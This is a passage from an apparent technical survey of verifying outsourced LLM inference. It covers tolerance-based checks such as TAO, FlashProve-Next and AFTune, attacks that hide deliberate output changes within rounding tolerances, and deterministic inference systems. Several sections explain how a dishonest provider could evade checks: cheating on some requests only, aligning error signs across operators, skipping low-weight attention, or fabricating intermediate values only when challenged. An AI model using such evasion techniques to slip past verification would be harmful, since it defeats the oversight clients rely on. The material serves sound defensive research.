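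To detect subtler changes, the verifier must average over many answers, so a provider can make detection harder by cheating only some of the time. If it cheats on one request in ten, the average score rises by only a tenth as much. Because random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, the verifier then needs about 100 times as many tokens. A change that normally takes 3,000 tokens to detect would take 300,000, which would still cost about a dollar to check. But extra tokens do not remove a constant difference between GPUs, and a provider could keep the average rise below it.

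### Speculative decoding

Karvonen and colleagues did not test Token-DiFR on speculative decoding because their version of vLLM did not support it. In standard speculative decoding, an output token can be a small model's draft that the large model accepted, a replacement drawn from adjusted probabilities after a rejection, or an extra token drawn from the large model after it accepted all the drafts.

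These steps use random numbers differently from ordinary sampling. An honest provider would therefore probably look like one using the wrong seed, which Token-DiFR flags within a few hundred tokens. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record which of the three ways produced each token. The verifier would then run both models over the finished text and calculate how likely each token was, given the seed and the record. Other versions of speculative decoding would need their own rules.

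Spot checks at a temperature of zero should still work with speculative decoding, because the standard method then keeps a drafted token only if it is the large model's first choice. Cross-entropy checks and comparisons of samples should also work, because the method does not change the probabilities of the answers. A client whose provider keeps no such record can therefore still run these checks, but they are less sensitive or easier to evade.

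## How much an adversary can hide inside a tolerance

A tolerance wide enough for honest rounding also accepts deliberate changes of the same size. For example, *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) treats any change within its calibrated error budget as floating-point noise. How much this matters depends on the provider's goal. To save money, a provider has to replace most of the computation with something cheaper, which changes nearly every number in the model. To get a particular answer, such as the rejection of a loan application, it can run the whole model and add small changes where they have the most effect. Yao and colleagues call the first cheap cheating and the second targeted cheating.

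### What a cheaper model leaves behind

Storing a weight in 4 bits rounds it to one of 16 levels, which typically shifts it by about a tenth of an average weight's size. Every matrix multiplication that uses these weights then produces outputs that are off by roughly 10%. Rounding a result to bfloat16 changes it by at most 0.4%, and honest FP32 runs differ from each other by far less.

Yao and colleagues state that model swaps and undeclared quantization typically fall far outside TAO's worst-case bounds, but give no measurements to support this. Their experiments alter a model's intermediate values but not its weights.

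Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, describes a system that produces cryptographic proofs for individual answers, and includes the kind of measurement that TAO lacks. Song derived an error limit for each operator from the rules of bfloat16 rounding. Song then simulated a provider that had promised Qwen3-0.6B but answered six prompts in various dishonest ways. The percentages below show how much of the work, weighted by its computing cost, broke the limits:

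| Change | Checked at every matrix multiplication | Checked only between layers | Typical largest error in a failing step, as a multiple of its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 82% | 100% | 1,380 to 41,962 |
| 4-bit weights | 68% | 76% | 293 to 2,126 |
| 8-bit floating-point weights | 68% | 3% | 55 to 312 |
| Attention to the last 16 tokens only | 8% | 0% | 13,630 |

The quantized multiplications account for 68% of the computation, so every one of them failed. This supports Yao and colleagues' claim, although the model is small and Song simulated the 8-bit format. TAO's FP32 bounds should make quantization even easier to detect, because they are usually tighter than bfloat16 limits.

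Checking only between layers missed most of the 8-bit errors, because the limit for a whole layer must allow for rounding in all its operators. Checking each operator separately is therefore much better at detecting subtle quantization.

The margin also depends on which honest set-ups the tolerance must cover. By default, PyTorch lets NVIDIA's library keep some partial sums in bfloat16. With that setting, honest results exceeded Song's limits by up to 39 times. Song estimates that covering this case would require a tolerance 5 to 40 times looser, which would leave little margin for detecting 8-bit weights.

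### Savings that fit inside the tolerance

In a long text, most earlier tokens get very little attention weight, so a dishonest provider can save money by skipping them without causing large errors. If 20,000 of them have a combined weight of 0.1%, skipping them changes the attention output by about 0.1%, which is less than the error a single rounding to bfloat16 can introduce.

Song tested how much computation a provider could save this way on Qwen3-4B, using an idealised method that was given the true attention weights in advance. It dropped the tokens with the lowest weights as long as each attention result stayed within half of its error limit. This cut total computation by 12% to 15% for texts of 4,096 tokens and by 52% to 55% for texts of 32,768 tokens, where attention makes up most of the computation. If the provider also had to record the size of the sum inside softmax, the saving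 on the longest texts fell to between 33% and 37%.

These figures are upper limits, because a real provider would have to guess which tokens have low weights before computing them. The client might not notice any loss of quality, but it would pay for work that the provider skipped. TAO requires providers to declare such shortcuts, but its checks can't detect one that stays within the tolerance. A provider would gain much less in FP32, because the dropped weights would have to be far smaller.

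### TAO's attack study

Yao and colleagues also tested targeted cheating. Their simulated provider knew the weights, the input, every threshold and the rules for disputes. It could change any operator's output within that operator's limits. A standard optimisation method searched for a combination of changes that would make the model predict a chosen class or token.

They attacked the image classifier ResNet-152, the text classifier BERT-large, and Qwen3-8B, which had to predict the next token of a web text. For each input, they ranked the possible wrong answers by how far their logits were below the winner's, divided the ranking into fifths and picked one target at random from each fifth. This gave 1,250 targets from 250 inputs for the empirical thresholds and 2,500 targets from 500 inputs for the worst-case bounds. The ranges show how the success rate varied across the five groups:

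| Limits on each change | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bounds | 0% | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Deterministic bounds | 14.6% to 58.6% | 0% | 6.4% to 12.6% |

No attacks succeeded under the empirical thresholds, even with the full safety factor of 3. The deterministic bounds are the least likely to wrongly flag an honest provider, but they allowed the most attacks to succeed, including nearly a third of those on BERT-large.

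On Qwen3-8B, 38 of 2,500 attacks succeeded under the probabilistic bounds, and 12 still succeeded with the bounds halved. In TAO, a provider that passes this check must also satisfy a committee that applies the empirical thresholds. Without an honest committee, TAO would rely only on the worst-case bounds.

### What zero successes can support

With no successes in 1,250 attempts, the 95% upper limit on this attack's success rate against similar targets is about 0.24%. If the five attempts on each input tend to succeed or fail together, the limit could be as high as 1.2%. Neither limit applies to a better attack, which might find a harmful combination that this search missed.

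The choice of targets is a bigger limitation. Qwen3-8B has about 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so even the nearest fifth contains about 30,000. The published averages imply that targets in that group started about 18 logits behind the winning token. A real attacker would often prefer a plausible alternative, such as "no" instead of "yes", which may be only one or two logits behind.

With the safety factor of 3, the failed attacks still narrowed the gap on Qwen3-8B by an average of about 2 logits, enough for a token with a probability of 9% to overtake one with 60%. Cooper and colleagues found gaps below 0.1 at about 1% of positions. If small gaps are spread evenly, perhaps one position in five has a second token within 2 logits of the top one. This is only a rough guide to how often an attacker could switch tokens, because similar tokens may be harder to push apart than unrelated ones.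 But the study doesn't show that TAO would prevent a provider from choosing between two plausible tokens.

The thresholds were much more restrictive for BERT-large, where failed attacks narrowed the gap by only about 0.06 logits. A client that needs a classification may therefore get much better protection than one that needs generated text.

All these results are for FP32 and a single prediction. A test of this size could easily have missed a success rate of 0.2% per token, but at that rate an attacker would succeed on about two tokens in a 1,000-token answer.

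### Attacks in bfloat16

Jin and colleagues included easier targets in their March 2026 study. Their system, AFTune, records the values that pass between blocks of layers, and trusted hardware later recomputes some of the blocks.

Researchers searched for the smallest changes to the recorded values that would alter the predictions of two language models and two image models. One version of the attack aimed for a specific answer, while the other accepted any different answer, including the runner-up. In many configurations, the changes needed were about as small as the errors from honest recomputation in bfloat16. Attacks on the later layers needed the smallest changes.

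AFTune's test is also more permissive than TAO's in one respect, because it computes a single relative error for a whole tensor. An attacker can therefore concentrate the permitted error in a few numbers. If a tensor holds 4,096 values of size 1 and the tolerance is 1%, a provider could change one value by 0.64 and leave the others alone. TAO's thresholds for the largest differences would catch that. TAO might therefore hold up better in bfloat16, but Yao and colleagues haven't tested this.

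In FP32, honest errors were far smaller than even the smallest successful change, so Jin and colleagues call FP32 the minimum precision for checking inference. A threshold close to the honest error would therefore stop these attacks, but this doesn't show that TAO's limits are tight enough, because a provider in TAO can alter thousands of operators instead of a few block boundaries.

Changing the model's weights is much harder to hide. Jin and colleagues found that planting a hidden trigger, or making the model get a chosen example wrong, took weight changes far larger than the differences that arise when a verifier repeats honest bfloat16 training. A provider can therefore stay much closer to honest behaviour if it wants to influence one answer rather than every answer.

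### Is live service too fast to attack?

Jin and colleagues reply that attacks during inference would still be difficult in practice, because the provider would have to solve an optimisation problem for each request while the client expects an answer within moments. They did not time the attack, and they call this difficulty a practical mitigation, not a guarantee.

A rough estimate supports the claim that, in a short conversation, a person waiting for a chatbot would notice the delay caused by an adversary's search. An honest request took about a third of a second on the two language models tested. If that is one pass through the model, and each step of the search takes three passes, 100 steps would take about 100 seconds.

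But the argument doesn't cover several common cases. A client that labels documents overnight won't notice the delay, and neither will one that already waits minutes for a reasoning model. A provider can prepare changes in advance for prompts it expects. It may also need to alter only one token, and can then run the model honestly on the altered text.

The argument also assumes that the provider must fix its intermediate values when it returns the answer. In TAO it doesn't have to, because $C_0$ doesn't cover those values and the provider publishes them only once a dispute begins. A provider could return a false answer immediately and search for values to justify it only if someone objects. It would lose its deposit if the search failed, but it would save that computation on every unchallenged request.

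A commitment to the intermediate values, published with the answer, would close this gap. As an indication of the overhead, AFTune's recordings added 4% to 15% to the response time of the two language models and took up 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes per request.

Yao and colleagues also argue that targeted cheating loses money. They set the profit at $R - C''$, where $R$ is the client's fee and $C''$ is the cost of the attack, which they argue is much larger. Like their penalty formula, this leaves out what the false answer is worth to the provider. If an honest answer costs 0.1 cents to compute and the attack costs 300 times as much, the attack costs 30 cents. That is far more than the client's fee, but very little compared with the value of a loan decision or a large purchase.

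### How permitted errors add up

Earlier measurements showed that rounding errors in honest runs stay about the same size from the first layers to the last. Yao and colleagues conclude that permitted errors "do not naturally compound". This holds for rounding errors, which point in random directions and mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose the directions so that the errors add up.

Suppose 4,096 values each change by one unit and the next operator adds them up. If the signs are random, the sum typically changes by about 64 units, the square root of 4,096. If the attacker makes all the signs match, it changes by 4,096. The attacker can also make changes add up from one operator to the next. This helps explain how changes limited to roughly the size of honest differences, mostly between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ before the safety factor, could shift Qwen3-8B's logits by about 2.

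After such an attack, the challenger would see final logits well outside their thresholds and open a dispute. But the search would not find any single operator whose output was outside its limits, given the agreed inputs. Under TAO's rules, the provider would win and the challenger would lose its deposit. A committee that ran the whole model could detect the discrepancy, but each member would need far more computing power.

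Errors don't have to grow over many tokens to change the answer, because each altered token becomes part of the text and the model continues from it without further interference. If 1% of positions have two nearly tied tokens, a 1,000-token answer contains about ten such positions. A provider that can choose either token at each one could produce about $2^{10} = 1,024$ different answers. A tie-break rule prevents this only if the provider can't shift the logits it uses.

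Sampling gives the provider a similar freedom. Song estimates it for a sampling rule that puts tokens into groups of 32 before choosing one. Suppose a token should appear 10% of the time, and the others in its group have almost no chance. With bfloat16 logits and a temperature of 1, the provider could raise that rate up to about 12% to 17%. With FP32 logits, the limit would be about 10.1%. Song therefore requires FP32 logits, even when the rest of the model runs in a smaller format.

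### A budget for tolerated errors

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) formally analyzes accumulated tolerance in differentially private training, rather than in inference. This kind of training adds noise so that no single person's data has much influence on the model. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to cheat.

In their system, untrusted GPUs calculate each training update, and trusted hardware on the CPU recomputes a random tenth of them. The hardware decides whether to check an update only after receiving it. Ge and colleagues point out that if the verifier ignored every difference below a fixed tolerance, small deviations could "accumulate without bound". They therefore keep a running total:

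1. The verifier measures the difference between the GPU's update and its own, as a fraction of the largest update the rules allow.
2. If the difference is small, the verifier accepts the update but adds the difference to the total. It stops the training run if the total exceeds a limit.
3. If the difference is larger, the verifier recomputes the update in FP64, because ordinary rounding occasionally causes a large difference. It accepts the update if the FP64 result is close enough, but stops the run if this happens too often.
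4. If the difference is still too large, the verifier stops the run immediately.

Because the checks are random, the running total covers about a tenth of all the small deviations. If its limit were 0.5, for example, a trainer whose small deviations added up to much more than 5 would probably exceed it. The formal proof adds a margin for luck and also covers the updates that the verifier accepts after an FP64 check. The total tolerated deviation then stays within the following budgets, except with a probability of at most 5%:

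| Model | Budget for the whole run |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 5.48 |
| GPT-2 | 9.50 |
| Image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 | 2.51 |

A budget of 9.50 means the tolerated deviations together are no larger than about ten maximum-size updates in a run of thousands. The bound holds even if the trainer adapts its strategy, as long as it can't predict the checks.

The budget limits the size of the deviations but not the harm they do. In Ge and colleagues' experiments, 50 fully forged updates improved accuracy or text quality by less than one point on all but one task, where the gain was 2.3 points. This suggests a budget of ten is of little use to a trainer that wants a better model. But under their worst-case analysis, the loss of privacy could be much larger if the trainer uses forged updates to expose one person's data.

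An inference verifier could keep a similar total for each provider, with a budget that grows with the number of requests. This could expose a provider that, on every request, uses slightly more of the tolerance than honest rounding does. But it would work poorly against targeted cheating, because the provider may only want to alter a single answer, whereas an attack on training needs many small deviations that push the same model in one direction.

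To limit an attack spread over thousands of operators, the verifier would need to cap the total deviation across all operators in each answer. An honest run's total would be a small and fairly predictable fraction of the cap, while the attack's would be much larger. TAO has no such cap, and adding one would mean recomputing much of the model instead of a single operator.

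## Inference software that produces identical bits

An adversary can hide changes inside a tolerance only because honest runs differ. On a fixed type of GPU with fixed software, most of the variation comes from how many requests the server processes together, so developers worked on that first.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for one request in the same order, however many other requests share the GPU. Operations that process each number separately, such as adding two tensors, are already batch-invariant. Thinking Machines therefore had to replace only the normalization, matrix multiplication and attention kernels, which compute sums.

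A normalization layer adds up the squares of the numbers in a token's hidden state. An ordinary kernel gives each token to one core when there are many tokens, but it may split each token's sum among several cores when there are few, which changes the order of the additions. The batch-invariant version always uses one core per token. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches don't take long anyway.

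For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines compiled a single configuration that never splits the sums and used it for every shape. It was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, and the slowdown was largest for very small batches, which fill only a fraction of each tile.

Attention is harder because a kernel can't avoid splitting the sum. In decode, each request has only one new token, so without splitting, a single core would have to process a long conversation while the others sat idle. Ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces based on how many cores are free. A text of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and two pieces of 500 on a busy one. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, and a busy core handles several pieces in turn.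 The engine also writes new tokens into the KV cache before attention starts, so the boundaries don't depend on which tokens were already cached.

### What batch invariance costs

Thinking Machines timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, and the first deterministic version took 55. A deterministic version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than standard vLLM.

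SGLang and vLLM have since added deterministic modes. In January 2026, *LLM-42* reported that SGLang's mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% on Llama 3.1 8B. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a similar loss of about 34%. Thinking Machines' matrix kernel performed worse in *LLM-42*'s tests than in Thinking Machines' own, reaching 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for cuBLAS. The kernel is written in Triton, a general language for GPU kernels, and doesn't use some features of newer chips that cuBLAS uses.

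The slowdown can be much greater for large models on several GPUs. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) served Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The highest figures may partly reflect queueing, because slower kernels on a busy server also make later requests wait.

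Much of this slowdown is avoidable. Xin and colleagues point out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change when the engine switches from one to another as the batch changes. The deterministic modes prevent switching by keeping one slow but safe kernel for each operator. Detent keeps the fast kernels and holds constant only the values that make the engine switch. For attention on Llama 3.1 70B, the engine's choice of kernel has 26 parts, only three of which depend on the batch. Detent finds these automatically and tests which fixed values run fastest for the expected traffic. With settings tuned for each load, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard engines.

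A verifier needs the fixed values to get the same bits, because they are part of the computation. These values suit one kind of traffic, and using values tuned for a different workload could make serving 4.17 times slower. A provider whose traffic changes will therefore want to change them, and should record when it does.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also describes batch-invariant kernels. DeepSeek replaces cuBLAS and uses two kernels for decode. The second is designed to add numbers in the same order as the first, so the server can use whichever is faster without changing the result. DeepSeek calls the overhead of this method negligible but gives no figure. If that is right, the large slowdowns in SGLang and vLLM come from general-purpose kernels rather than from batch invariance itself. But DeepSeek wrote its kernels for its own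 model, and a provider that serves dozens of models would need equally good ones for each.

### Matching in prefill and decode

Batch invariance is not enough for a verifier that checks a finished answer in one prefill pass, because prefill and decode must match too. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested this on an H200 with recent versions of vLLM and SGLang in their deterministic modes. They compared complete sets of logits and counted how many pairs matched in every bit:

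| Engine and attention kernel | Llama 3.1 8B, different batches | Llama 3.1 8B, prefill and decode | Gemma 3 4B, different batches | Gemma 3 4B, prefill and decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention-3 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, Triton | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 242 of 296 | 192 of 384 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention-3 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 206 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
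| SGLang, Triton | 296 of 296 | 3 of 384 | 256 of 296 | 3 of 384 |

Three of the four configurations worked perfectly on Llama, but none was even batch-invariant on Gemma. A client therefore can't assume that a "deterministic" switch works for its model, and a verifier that relied on one for Gemma would constantly accuse honest providers. Qin and colleagues note that these mismatches are not necessarily bugs, because the developers may never have intended the modes to cover every case.

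The inference engine Vosti comes with a computer-checked proof in two parts. The first shows that the engine always gives the kernels the right data for a request, even when it shares, deletes or recomputes parts of the KV cache. The second shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for every batch and every way of dividing the text. The proof still relies on the compiler to turn the kernels into machine code correctly. Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and both standard engines.

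### Generating fast and re-checking

*LLM-42* avoids rewriting most kernels. It relies on a weaker property that most of them already have, which is that they add in the same order whenever the input has the same shape. A request's result then doesn't depend on its place in the batch, as long as the total size is fixed. The method works as follows:

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other prompts, so the first token is always the same.
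2. It generates the next tokens with its normal kernels, in whatever batch is convenient.
3. After a set number of tokens, it runs them through the model again in a single pass of fixed shape, adding dummy tokens if there are too few.
4. If the second pass disagrees with a token, the server keeps everything before that token, takes the second pass's choice in its place and discards the rest. The client receives only checked tokens.
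5. The server overwrites the KV cache with values from the second pass, because matching tokens can still leave slightly different values behind.

The second pass is efficient because it handles many tokens at once. Mismatches are rare, and more than half of requests needed no correction. Checking longer stretches is more efficient but wastes more work when a token is wrong. With 32 tokens per check, the server had to generate 6.8% more tokens than it delivered, and with 256 it had to generate 46% more. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together, for example 32 tokens from each of eight.

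A client can ask for identical bits on some requests and not others. The table shows throughput as a share of SGLang's standard mode, for short chats and for summaries of long scientific papers:

| Workload | SGLang's deterministic mode | LLM-42, 2% of requests deterministic | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 64% | 96% | 85% | 69% | 58% |
| Papers | 70% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 84% |

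SGLang's deterministic mode cannot be turned on for only some requests. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed identical bits, all 11 had to use the slow kernels, and throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. With LLM-42, throughput was 911 tokens per second.

This advantage is less useful for catching dishonest providers. If a client marks only the requests that it might check, the provider learns which ones it can safely cheat on. The client would therefore have to mark every request. In that case, shown in the last column, LLM-42 is better than SGLang's mode for papers but worse for chats. LLM-42 also produces different results in prefill and decode, so a verifier would have to repeat the checks in passes of the same fixed shape instead of one large prefill pass. For the same reason, LLM-42 can't reuse the KV cache between requests, and agents depend on that reuse to keep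 costs down.

Two later systems fix the shape during generation, which removes the need for a second pass. *CoRun* (2026) pads every batch to a set size and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. *BlockLock* (2026) measured an extra delay of 5.4% to 6.9% on two Qwen3 models, whereas vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled the time. The BlockLock tests used groups of four requests, far fewer than a busy server handles. Padding also wastes work on a quiet server, because the GPU processes the dummy entries too.

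### Using a different number of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels don't help when a provider spreads the model over two GPUs and the verifier uses four, because tensor parallelism regroups the sums. Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding in a fixed tree. Suppose a sum has eight parts, $t_1$ to $t_8$. The order is always

$$\big((t_1+t_2)+(t_3+t_4)\big)+\big((t_5+t_6)+(t_7+t_8)\big)$$

One GPU can compute the whole expression. Two GPUs can each compute one of the large brackets and then add the two results. With four, each computes one of the small brackets. The additions are the same in every case, and only the GPU that performs each one changes. An ordinary kernel on one GPU would add $t_1$ through $t_8$ from left to right, which two GPUs can't do in parallel.

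Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 problems with fixed random seeds in 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. Standard software gave an average of 12 different answers per problem. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced this to 7.9, and adding the tree reduced it to one. The other three models they tested also gave a single answer.

On four H20 GPUs, the complete system took 22% to 63% longer than standard inference. Batch invariance accounted for 10 to 33 percentage points of this and the tree for another 5 to 30. The tree kernel reached 63% of cuBLAS's speed at large batch sizes, partly because it has to store more intermediate totals. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a demonstration they have not yet optimized, and they leave quantized models to future work.

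### EigenAI: equality instead of a threshold

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a verification service that relies on inference producing identical bits. A client's request specifies the software container (a package holding the program and its libraries), the GPU model, the driver version, the sampling settings and the seed. The provider runs the model, signs hashes of the request and the output, and publishes an encrypted copy of both. Anyone may then challenge the result for a set period.

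In a challenge, each member of a committee repeats the request on the same type of GPU and votes on whether the output matches byte for byte. The members run the request inside trusted hardware, which can decrypt the prompt without showing it to them. If fewer than two thirds of the members find a match, the provider loses its deposit. The committee needs no calibration inputs, percentile profiles or safety factors, and honest members have no borderline cases to disagree about. Attacks like those on TAO, which spread small errors over thousands of operators, would fail because any change to the output counts as a mismatch.

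The strength of the check depends on what the output hash covers. Alves and colleagues make recording the logits optional. If the hash covers only the text, a provider could answer a yes-or-no question with a much smaller model and still match whenever both models give the same answer. A client who only wants the right answer may not mind, but the match doesn't prove which model ran. Hashing the logits as well makes the substitution detectable, because a different model would almost never produce the same bits.

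To test their software, Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines and hashed the prompt, logits and tokens together. All 10,000 runs matched, including runs on different machines and with different numbers of GPUs. The number of GPUs probably made no difference because the service builds on llama.cpp, which by default gives each GPU whole layers instead of slices of every matrix. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100, although the logits differed by only about $10^{-7}$. Much of the text may still have been the same, but we can't tell from a hash that also covers the logits.

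These results are good evidence that the computation repeats under the four tested conditions, which vary the machine, the number of GPUs and the GPU model, but not the number of simultaneous requests. The conversation tests described earlier also showed that reusing the KV cache changes llama.cpp's output, so a provider would have to control or record the cache's state as well.

EigenAI requires providers to use one GPU model, exact versions of CUDA and the driver, and a container identified by its hash. Providers must also turn off atomic additions and autotuning. They must turn on error-correcting memory because Alves and colleagues traced some mismatches during testing to faulty memory chips. With an exact check, one flipped bit could cost an honest provider its deposit, while a tolerance-based check would often accept the result despite the error.

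Alves and colleagues report that their matrix kernels run at 95% to 98% of cuBLAS's speed and call the loss negligible. That comparison covers individual kernels, so it doesn't show how llama.cpp compares with an engine such as vLLM on a busy server, which is what determines a provider's costs.

### RepOps: one order for every GPU

Some marketplaces can't require a single GPU model. Gensyn wants its network to run on everything from data centres to MacBooks, according to Arun and colleagues. Its RepOps library, which supplies the reproducible operators required to resolve disputes in Verde, therefore makes every device perform floating-point operations in the same order.

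RepOps lets a GPU compute the thousands of separate sums in a matrix multiplication at once and in any order, but adds the products within each sum in order, from first to last. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines.

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch and NVIDIA's own kernels. For large matrices, multiplication took about 35% longer on a T4 and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090. For small matrices of 256 by 256, it took about three times as long, because they contain too few separate sums to keep the GPU busy. The extra time for whole models also varied widely:

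| Model (inference) | T4, 16 GB | A100, 40 GB | A100, 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | 74% | 84% | not tested |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 218% | 58% | not tested |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | not tested | not tested | 98% |

These figures understate the slowdown for most providers, because both sides of the comparison used FP32. RepOps supports only FP32, the format in which GPUs follow the IEEE 754 rules most widely. A provider that normally serves a model in bfloat16 would have to store weights twice as large and give up tensor cores, whose peak bfloat16 speed on an A100 is 16 times the chip's ordinary FP32 speed. The loss would be smaller in decode, which depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the weights, but it would still add to the slowdowns in the table.

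RepOps, as described in the paper, also works only when each party runs the model on a single GPU. In FP32, an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold at most 20 billion weights, which rules out most of the models that clients have reason to outsource. Zhang and colleagues' fixed tree might offer a way to remove the single-GPU limit, but their kernels use tensor cores and so might not produce identical bits on different chips.

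### Recording how numbers were rounded

In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed another method, for checking model training. As Arun and colleagues describe it, both parties compute in a more precise format than they need, such as FP64, and then round the results to FP32. Differences between GPUs affect only the last digits of the FP64 numbers, so rounding normally removes these differences.

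The exception is a number close to the midpoint between two FP32 values, which two GPUs may round in different directions. The same can happen when rounding to whole numbers. If one GPU computes 6.4999999 and another 6.5000001, the first result rounds to 6 and the second to 7. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such numbers, and the verifier follows the log. The verifier should accept a logged direction only if its own number is also close to the midpoint. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could use the log to shift any number it liked.

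This method slowed the training of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and produced 18 megabytes of log per step. RepOps slowed the training of a Llama model with 1 billion weights by a factor of about 1.6, but it needs no log. Arun and colleagues also object that nothing guarantees that the differences stay within the extra digits. For instance, subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers can leave a small result with a relatively large error.

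It is unclear whether the method would suit inference. FP64 is reasonably fast on data-centre chips such as the A100, but consumer GPUs such as the RTX 4090 run it at one sixty-fourth of their FP32 speed. A provider serving in bfloat16 could use FP32 as the more precise format. However, FP32 has only 16 more binary digits of precision than bfloat16, compared with the 29 that FP64 adds to FP32, so many more numbers would fall close enough to a midpoint to need an entry in the log.

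### Why 8-bit integers are not enough

Integer addition gives the same total in any order, and many providers already store weights and activations as 8-bit integers (INT8), so their models might already seem reproducible.

*The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) compared vLLM's two interchangeable kernels for INT8 matrix multiplication on a single RTX 4090. One kernel is based on NVIDIA's CUTLASS library and the other is written in Triton. Chen ran an INT8 version of Qwen3-1.7B with each kernel and changed nothing else. In an initial test, the model reproduced its answers exactly after a restart when it used the same kernel. But when Chen compared the two kernels on 64 prompts with 256-token answers, the model's answers differed on every prompt.

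The sums themselves can't be responsible. The largest product in these models is 16,256, so a 32-bit integer can hold the total of up to 132,104 products without overflowing, far more than any layer needs. The difference arises when the kernel rescales the total. It multiplies the total by two scales, one for the activations and one for the weights, and may do so in either order. Suppose the total is 123, the scales are 0.137 and 0.211, and each step keeps three digits:

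$$123\times0.137\to16.9,\qquad 16.9\times0.211\to3.57$$

$$0.137\times0.211\to0.0289,\qquad 123\times0.0289\to3.55$$

A GPU keeps more digits than this, so the effect is much smaller. When Chen gave both kernels identical inputs, only about five output numbers in a million differed, and never by more than one bfloat16 step. But these differences appeared in 188 of the 196 layers in the 1.7-billion-weight model. When both kernels processed the same text, their next tokens differed at 4.7% of positions, mostly where the top logits were close.

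Chen confirmed the cause by rounding the weight scales to powers of two. Multiplying a floating-point number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so it normally causes no rounding. With the rounded scales, the kernels produced the same answers in all eight test cases on the small model and all 16 on Qwen3-8B. This is not yet a remedy, because changing the scales changes the model, and Chen did not measure the effect on accuracy. The whole model is also still not reproducible. Attention and normalization use floating point, and 2.9% of tokens differed between prefill and decode.

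Specifying the order of the two multiplications would be a smaller change than altering the scales. A contract that specifies only "INT8" leaves open both that order and everything outside the matrix multiplications.

### Integer arithmetic throughout

Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, removes floating point from the whole inference run. The software, tritify, converts the weights to integers once, before the run. It represents each scale as an integer and a power of two, and rounds by a fixed rule. It looks up exponentials in a precomputed table and computes inverse square roots with integer operations. Every step therefore has exactly one correct result on any machine.

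Qwen2.5-0.5B produced logits with the same hash on an Apple M3 Max (ARM) and an AMD server (x86), even though their processors use different instruction sets. Karim also spread GLM-4.5-Air, which has 107 billion weights, across three machines. The model gave the same seven-token answer as it did on a single machine, and the internal values matched after each of the 46 layers.

The integer model does not exactly match the floating-point original. On a test text, the two ranked the same token first at 509 of 512 positions. A client would therefore have to agree to buy the integer version, and the verifier would check the provider against that version.

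Speed is a bigger obstacle. Even with the fastest settings tested, the half-billion-weight Qwen model took 11.4 seconds for a single pass over 512 tokens, and Karim doesn't claim to match the speed of ordinary inference. Karim ran the whole-model tests on CPUs and has shown matching bits on a GPU only for a matrix multiplication. GLM-4.5-Air's integers took up 427 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the model needs in bfloat16.

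tritify's results also still depend on the batch. The software chooses the scale for a group of activations from the largest value in the group. If another request in the batch contains a larger value, the scale changes, and so does the rounding of every other number. Prefill and decode can differ for the same reason. Giving each token its own scale would fix this. Karim credits a project called detllm with doing so, and with getting identical results for the small Qwen3-0.6B model on two generations of NVIDIA GPU and three makes of CPU.

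Karim has tested only honest machines and leaves a protocol for catching dishonest ones to future work. The dispute games described earlier could serve as that protocol, since they require bitwise reproducibility.

### What providers give up

Yao and colleagues' objection that identical bits would force providers to discard mature software is now much weaker for a single type of GPU. LLM-42 keeps cuBLAS for matrix multiplication. Detent replaces cuBLAS and uses a modified attention kernel, but still comes close to normal speed. A provider that keeps cuBLAS is tied to one version of it, and can't install an update that makes the model faster unless its verifiers install it too.

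Any remaining slowdown affects every request, including those that nobody checks. SGLang's deterministic mode runs Llama 3.1 8B at 64% to 76% of normal throughput, which raises the GPU cost of each answer by 32% to 56%. Re-checking 5% of the answers in a prefill pass would add less than 2%. A client that insists on exact checks would therefore save little by auditing fewer answers, because most of the added cost comes from making inference reproducible.

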